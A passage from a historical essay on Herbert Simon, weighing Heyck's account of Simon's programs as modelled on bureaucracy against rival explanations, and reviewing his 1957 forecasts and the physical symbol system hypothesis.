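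Heyck also stresses the institutions behind it. The Ford Foundation, RAND and the Council supported the seminar, and Simon, Miller and two other attendees later helped persuade the National Institute of Mental Health to fund computers for psychological research. Young psychologists who wanted to try simulation in the 1960s therefore had somewhere to apply for funding.

Simon used his position more directly at Carnegie Tech, where he lobbied to force a restructuring of the graduate psychology program, according to Gibbens's account of pages 258–259 of Heyck's biography. Gibbens takes this as an example of Simon outmaneuvering his opponents. Simon himself recalled limited success in a letter that Gigerenzer and Goldstein quote. From about 1961 he, Newell and Bert Green had federal money for simulation, and they told the department's younger members that it was the wave of the future. Most of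 them "felt pushed" and stayed as close as they dared to behaviorism, the older psychology of stimulus and response. Simon thought that the number of information-processing researchers there doubled or tripled between about 1973 and 1979. The department thus changed slowly despite Simon's power over the program and the federal money, and Gigerenzer and Goldstein think that psychologists first had to get used to computers.

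### The forecasts of 1957

Simon had not made the psychologists' acceptance easier with a speech he gave in Pittsburgh on November 14, 1957, at the banquet of the Operations Research Society of America. He and Newell wrote it together and published it as *Heuristic Problem Solving* (Simon and Newell, 1958). Simon told the audience that there were now "machines that think, that learn, and that create", and that in a visible future they would handle as wide a range of problems as the human mind. He made four forecasts for the next ten years:

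- **Chess:** A computer would be world champion, unless the rules barred it. IBM's Deep Blue beat the champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, thirty years after the deadline.
- **Mathematics:** A computer would discover and prove an important new theorem. This too came true long after 1967, and AI has since helped to settle some of the most famous open problems, including the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026.
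- **Music:** A computer would write music that critics accepted as having considerable aesthetic value. Computers were already composing in 1957, but a stronger case came decades later with David Cope's program EMI, which, as Hutson (2003) describes in *Artificial Intelligence and Musical Creativity*, writes new pieces in the style of a given composer.
- **Psychology:** Most theories would take the form of computer programs, or of qualitative statements about them. By Heyck's count only 31 percent of articles in the *Psychological Review* used modeling of any kind around 1970, so this forecast failed as well, though psychologists later took up much of the language.

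Richard Bellman, the mathematician who had introduced dynamic programming, objected in a letter to the editor of *Operations Research* (1958). He suggested that would-be prophets should follow a "Principle of Optimism" and never make negative predictions. He also thought it irresponsible to say that machines think, learn and create without carefully explaining what those words mean when applied to machines. Simon and Newell replied (1958) that they meant exactly what people mean when they use those words about human beings.

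Bellman was right about the next ten years. His complaint about the words was also reasonable, because Simon and Newell did not say in their reply which facts about a machine would show that it thinks. But their position was at least consistent, because if a program can explain human thinking, it would be odd to need a different word for what the program does.

In the speech, Simon also promised managers more than the programs could deliver. He said most of an executive's decisions are ill-structured, because they involve words instead of numbers, the goal is vague, or no workable procedure exists. The Logic Theorist dealt with symbols and could search for a proof when there was no practical procedure for finding one. But it and GPS always had an exact goal, so neither could have helped Milwaukee's officials, who disagreed about what a good playground was.

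Most of the successes on the list came from methods other than Simon's. Deep Blue examined enormous numbers of positions and, as Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) notes, ran on vastly more powerful hardware than anyone had in 1957. Holme and Tsvetkova (2025), in *Artificially intelligent agents in the social and behavioral sciences*, point out that GPS is very different from AI based on machine learning. The designers of GPS wrote down the goals, differences and operators, whereas a modern system learns from data. Shrager and colleagues make a similar point about AI coding tools, which are far more capable than the Heuristic Compiler but mostly lack an explicit theory of how people program. The later achievements therefore support Simon's confidence in machines but do not confirm his account of human thought.

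### Minds and computers as symbol systems

In their Turing Award lecture, Newell and Simon (1976) stated the idea behind all this work as a general hypothesis that a physical symbol system has the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligence. A physical symbol system is a physical device that stores, combines and changes symbols. A digital computer is one example and, in their view, a human being is another.

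"Sufficient" means that a large enough symbol system can be intelligent if someone organizes it the right way. It does not mean that every computer is intelligent, or that anyone already knows the right program. "Necessary" means that anything with general intelligence, including a person, will turn out on examination to be a physical symbol system.

Sufficiency and necessity need different evidence. A program that solves a problem supports sufficiency, at least for that kind of problem, and Newell and Simon had been collecting such programs for twenty years. No program can establish necessity, because a successful symbol system does not rule out intelligence of some other kind. Newell and Simon had to base their case for necessity on psychology and on the lack of a rival that worked as well.

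Networks of artificial neurons later became such a rival. Their intelligence alone does not refute the hypothesis, since they usually run on digital computers, which are symbol systems. The harder question is whether symbols explain how a network solves a problem or only how the computer runs the network. To draw any conclusion about human thinking from the hypothesis, Newell and Simon needed it to mean that symbols explain how a problem is solved.

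In 1958 Newell and Simon wrote that both brains and computers could carry out the processes of problem solving, but they were defending a theory of how people do certain tasks. By 1976 they were making a claim about every intelligent thing. When Gigerenzer and Goldstein sent Simon a paper that called the computer a metaphor for the mind, he replied that he regarded his programs as psychological theories, with the same standing as the differential equations of physics.

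## How Heyck explains the program, and the rival explanations

Many engineers and mathematicians had computers in the mid-1950s, but very few thought of using one to model how a person looks for a proof. Heyck argues that Simon did because he already saw organizations as systems for processing information. In the two 2008 articles subtitled "Herbert Simon and the Bureaucratic Mind", Heyck argues that Simon grouped the computer with the organization and the mind, hoping to solve problems of choice and control in complex systems. Heyck adds in the second article that Simon saw the three as alike because each was, in Heyck's terms, both an organism and a bureaucracy.

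Together with the biography's account of Simon's earlier work, the argument comes to something like this:

1. People have limited knowledge and attention, so they can handle large problems only if an organization divides the problems up and supplies them with premises.
2. An organization does this by processing information, and what matters is how it arranges the work, not what its parts consist of.
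3. Minds and computers also pursue goals and adapt to their surroundings, as organisms do. Like bureaucracies, they work through a hierarchy of parts that follow procedures.
4. A theory of decisions in organizations therefore applies to minds too, and a computer program can state it and test it.

The likeness is Heyck's claim about Simon. The point about arrangement comes from Newell, Shaw and Simon, who said in 1958 that they were not comparing relays with nerve cells. The argument depends on this point because a city government, a brain and the JOHNNIAC have little else in common.

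On Heyck's account, Simon took the hierarchy in which people think and made it a model of thought itself. In *Administrative Behavior*, the city engineer works in a department under a council and gets premises from both. In the Logic Theorist (LT), the hierarchy is inside the program itself, where a main routine calls other routines to substitute, detach and chain.

Simon would probably have accepted much of this. In *Simon and the Sirens*, Daston (2015) quotes him as saying he would not object if people described all his scientific work as "largely a gloss" on *Administrative Behavior*. The remark comes from his autobiography, though, where he had reason to make his career look like a single project.

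### Is a hierarchy a bureaucracy?

"Bureaucracy" may be too strong a word for what Simon had in mind. In his 1962 essay "The Architecture of Complexity", which became a chapter of *The Sciences of the Artificial*, a hierarchy is just a system whose parts have smaller parts of their own. He argued for its advantages with a story about two watchmakers who make watches of a thousand pieces each. One assembles each watch in a single run, and the unfinished watch falls apart whenever he stops to answer the telephone. The other first makes units of ten pieces, which stay together when he is interrupted.

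If each step has a one percent chance of interruption, the second watchmaker finishes a unit without interruption about 90 percent of the time (0.99¹⁰). The first finishes a whole watch without interruption only about four times in 100,000 (0.99¹⁰⁰⁰).

Nobody in this story gives orders, and Simon meant it to apply to living things as well as to firms. In the blog post *Simon on Hierarchy*, Foss (2006) found it disturbing that Simon ranked hierarchy and organization above markets. Joe Mahoney answered in the comments that Simon didn't specify in the 1962 essay whether authority or a market should coordinate the parts. Spender, also in the comments, asked whether Simon's hierarchy was really so close to a traditional bureaucracy. If it wasn't, then for Heyck's comparison to hold, the programs must resemble an office in more than having parts within parts.

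### The likeness in detail

Heyck makes the overall comparison. The part-by-part comparisons below are illustrations drawn from Simon's theory and the programs, not from Heyck. Historians have made only one of them, between procedures and subroutines.

An employee's decision premises are like the information a program has before it starts. Simon thought that two equally capable people with the same premises would decide alike. The Logic Theorist (LT) illustrates this, because its methods stayed the same but what it could prove depended on the theorems in its memory. However, LT uses whatever information it is given, while an employee accepts the employer's choices only within a certain zone.

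Standard procedures are like subroutines, the smaller programs that a main program calls. According to Daston, subroutines began as an extension of the division of labor. Gigerenzer and Goldstein trace the idea to Gaspard de Prony, an engineer who organized the calculation of huge mathematical tables during the French Revolution. A few excellent mathematicians devised the formulas, seven or eight people trained in analysis worked below them, and 70 or 80 unskilled workers did millions of additions and subtractions. Charles Babbage later designed machines to replace such workers.

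Simon's family and students did something similar when they acted out LT with cards. Simon told Gigerenzer and Goldstein that he had never thought of the parallel and was delighted by it. The card exercise shows that an organization can literally run the program, which supports Heyck's explanation. But the people with the cards only had to follow instructions, which makes them more like Prony's workers than Simon's administrators. The city engineer, for example, contributes years of training.

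Delegation is like setting a subgoal. A council gives a department the job of making playgrounds safe, and the General Problem Solver (GPS) sets a subgoal of reducing a difference. But departments get attached to their jobs, as Simon had noticed in Milwaukee, and nothing in GPS corresponds to that attachment. Simon thought this gap mattered. Commenting on the proofs of a 1999 book by Gigerenzer's research group, he said that one deficiency of current theory was its failure to treat loyalty to groups as a major part of human motivation.

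LT's stopping rule is close to satisficing, since LT stops at the first proof it finds. The similarity has little to do with bureaucracy, because Simon's 1955 model described one person selling a house or playing chess. But LT has no standard to raise or lower as it searches, since a formula either completes the proof or doesn't.

The programs also left out most of the vagueness of real decisions. Gigerenzer and Goldstein point out that Simon's early work dealt with ill-structured problems. In Milwaukee, for example, he learned that managers often made small changes to last year's budget. Gigerenzer and Goldstein think computers need different methods for such problems than for chess, which has fixed rules and a fixed goal. Simon argued in 1973 that no real boundary separated the two kinds of problem. His view implies that LT and GPS continue the study of administration quite directly, while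 theirs implies that the programs keep some of its ideas about choice but drop much of its subject.

Some of the resemblance may also have come later, from computing. *Organizations as artificial intelligences* (2024) notes that organization theorists borrowed the concepts of search, heuristics and representation from AI. Simon's sentence making the premise the smallest unit of analysis dates from 1957, and he called organizations "machinery" for limited minds in 1978, so neither is evidence of what he thought before he used a computer.

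The best evidence for Heyck's account is what Simon wrote before the summer of 1954. By then he had described communication as the passing of premises, and had drafted a model of choice for organisms with limited computing ability. This seems enough to show that he came to the computer with a theory that suited it, though it doesn't show that he already thought of the mind as a bureaucracy.

### Did the computer suggest the theory?

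Gigerenzer and Goldstein give the computer itself a larger role. They argue that scientists often get theories from their tools. Using a tool every day gives scientists a new way to think about their subject, and colleagues accept the resulting theory more readily once they use the tool themselves.

Statistics is their other main example. Statistical tests became routine in psychology around 1955, and psychologists then began to explain perception as a kind of statistical test. In signal detection theory, someone listening for a faint sound has to balance the risk of a false alarm against the risk of missing the sound. The theory uses the same mathematics as one of the standard tests.

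According to Gigerenzer and Goldstein, the computer did the same for Simon. He learned to program in the summer of 1954 and later that summer began to think of people and computers as systems that manipulate symbols. They also quote him on EPAM, a program that models how people learn. He found it natural to suppose that people do one thing at a time because computers do. This is good evidence for their view, because Simon could not have got the idea from organizations, where many people work at once.

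Simon liked the argument but found it one-sided, and he objected to looking for first causes at all. He agreed that the computer was the crucial new thing, but said that only people already wondering how to describe humans as information processors could have seen this use for it. He thought this explained why the first people to see it came from the organization studies at Carnegie Tech and the air-defense experiments at RAND.

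Simon said that John McCarthy and Marvin Minsky had also independently thought of using computers to model symbolic processes, but that they took formal logic as their model and had "no glimpse of heuristic search". If so, people could see the computer as a processor of symbols without a background in administration. That background might still explain heuristic search, which distinguished Newell and Simon's programs. Simon was judging his own originality decades later, but the dates fit his account. He had drafted his model of limited choice in 1953, a year before he learned to program.

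Heyck's later essay *The Organizational Revolution and the Human Sciences* (2014) comes close to this position. It says that technologies of control gave researchers "tools to think with", and that influence ran in several directions between these technologies, organizations and social science. On this account, Simon could have got the idea that thought is serial from the computer and the idea that choice is limited from administration.

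Gigerenzer and Goldstein's account better explains the slow acceptance of Simon's psychology. Harvard's Center for Cognitive Studies, which George Miller had co-founded, had a computer in the 1960s but was still running no simulations of thinking in 1969. In an average week of 1965–66, the machine was in use for 83 hours, 56 of them for debugging and maintenance. Simon found this part of the account convincing. Heyck's emphasis on funding and training explains how some psychologists got started, but even those with a computer could spend most of their time on it getting it to work.

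### Operations research and Simon's partners

Philip Mirowski, a historian of economics who wrote *Machine Dreams* (2002), puts more weight on operations research, the use of mathematics to advise armed forces and companies on their decisions. By the mid-1950s the field had had some successes but risked becoming a specialized service, like accounting. Mirowski argues that Newell and Simon wanted to extend it to the ill-structured problems of generals and chief executives, and that AI began as a split from operations research. He also thinks they were deliberately vague about whether they wanted to simulate people or build tools for managers, because the vagueness helped them start a new discipline.

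Mirowski can explain several things that a study of Simon's ideas cannot. Some of the first university AI research was based in business schools, and AI depended heavily on military money, particularly from the Defense Department's research agency between 1962 and 1975. Its methods of searching through possible moves resembled those of game theory. Mirowski also argues that Britain was slow to start in AI because its operations researchers used simpler techniques and were less interested in computers.

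Much of this evidence concerns the field's growth after LT and GPS, so it does less to explain why the first programs worked as they did. RAND's support came early enough to influence them, since RAND employed Newell and Shaw and owned the JOHNNIAC. But RAND paid for a great deal of programming, and very little of it imitated human thought.

Military patronage and administration are not really competing explanations. Mamo (2011), in *Post-Industrial Engineering*, a history dissertation, points out that by the Second World War the military was itself a bureaucracy with serious manpower and logistics problems. Simon met Newell at a replica of a radar station, which was both a military project and a study of an organization. Mirowski also agrees with Heyck that Simon pictured the mind as a small bureaucratic hierarchy.

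Mamo argues that AI grew out of attempts to automate routine decisions in large organizations. This argument broadly supports Heyck's account, but it fits payroll work better than the Logic Theorist (LT), because Newell and Simon were mainly interested in problems for which nobody had a routine.

Heyck's explanation works less well for Simon's partners. Daston thinks the word "heuristics" probably came from Pólya, Newell's teacher at Stanford. Laird and Rosenbloom describe Newell's career as the pursuit of one issue, the nature of the human mind. Simon wrote that from the autumn of 1955 Newell aimed steadily at understanding the mind through computer simulation. Newell had worked on organizations before then, but a talk about recognizing patterns changed his direction.

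Shaw's motives fit Mirowski's explanation better. In a 1975 interview with the writer Pamela McCorduck, Shaw said he had seen AI as a way to go beyond operations research and the well-specified problems that computers could then handle. Simon's influences also extended beyond administration. He named the psychologists Otto Selz and Karl Duncker as predecessors, and Duncker had already asked people to think aloud while they solved problems.

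Heyck explains what Simon brought to the work better than he explains the work as a whole. Simon's satisficing and Pólya's advice to mathematicians both lead to selective search, and it is hard to tell from the programs how much each contributed.

### From one man to a generation

In *Cybernetics and the machinery of rationality*, Cohen-Cole (2007) reviewed the biography together with *Machine Dreams* and a biography of Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics. A biography of one man can explain only part of a program that had three authors and depended on RAND's computer.

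Gibbens found four friendly reviews, in journals of history, public administration and social science, but says that reviewers were impatient with Heyck's reluctance to judge whether Simon's project was valid. A historian can explain why Simon believed something without deciding whether it was true, but here the two questions are hard to separate. If people solve problems roughly as GPS does, Simon may have held his theory partly because he saw them do it, and his background in administration would explain less of his belief.

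Gibbens himself objects that the biography never discusses the social effects of Simon's research. He concludes from this that Heyck is deeply skeptical about improving society through technology, but the omission is weak evidence for that.

Heyck's second book, *Age of System* (2015), extends the argument to a generation of postwar social scientists. It connects their outlook with an "organizational revolution" and its technologies of communication and control. Bryson explains in *System and Interdisciplinarity in Historical Perspective* that Heyck calls this outlook the bureaucratic worldview. People who held it saw societies, organisms and machines as complex hierarchical systems and tried to model them in formal languages, especially mathematics. Bryson lists Simon, Wiener, Miller, the sociologist Talcott Parsons and the economist Paul Samuelson among its practitioners.

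*How Reason Almost Lost Its Mind*, which Daston wrote with five colleagues in 2013, covers some of the same people but connects them with the Cold War. It describes an "optimizing, formal, algorithmic, and mechanical" style of rationality. LT was formal and mechanical, but Simon had spent years arguing that people cannot optimize. The dates also favor Heyck, whose 2014 essay starts the story around 1920 and uses Chester Barnard as an example. Simon was studying Milwaukee's playgrounds more than ten years before the Cold War.

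The wider account relies less on one man's life, since so many people shared the outlook, but it also explains less about the programs. Heyck says that Parsons, Samuelson and Wiener shared the bureaucratic worldview, but none of them wrote a program that used rules of thumb to search for proofs. Explaining such a program still requires Simon's theory of limited choice, Newell's interest in heuristics, and a computer that Shaw could program.
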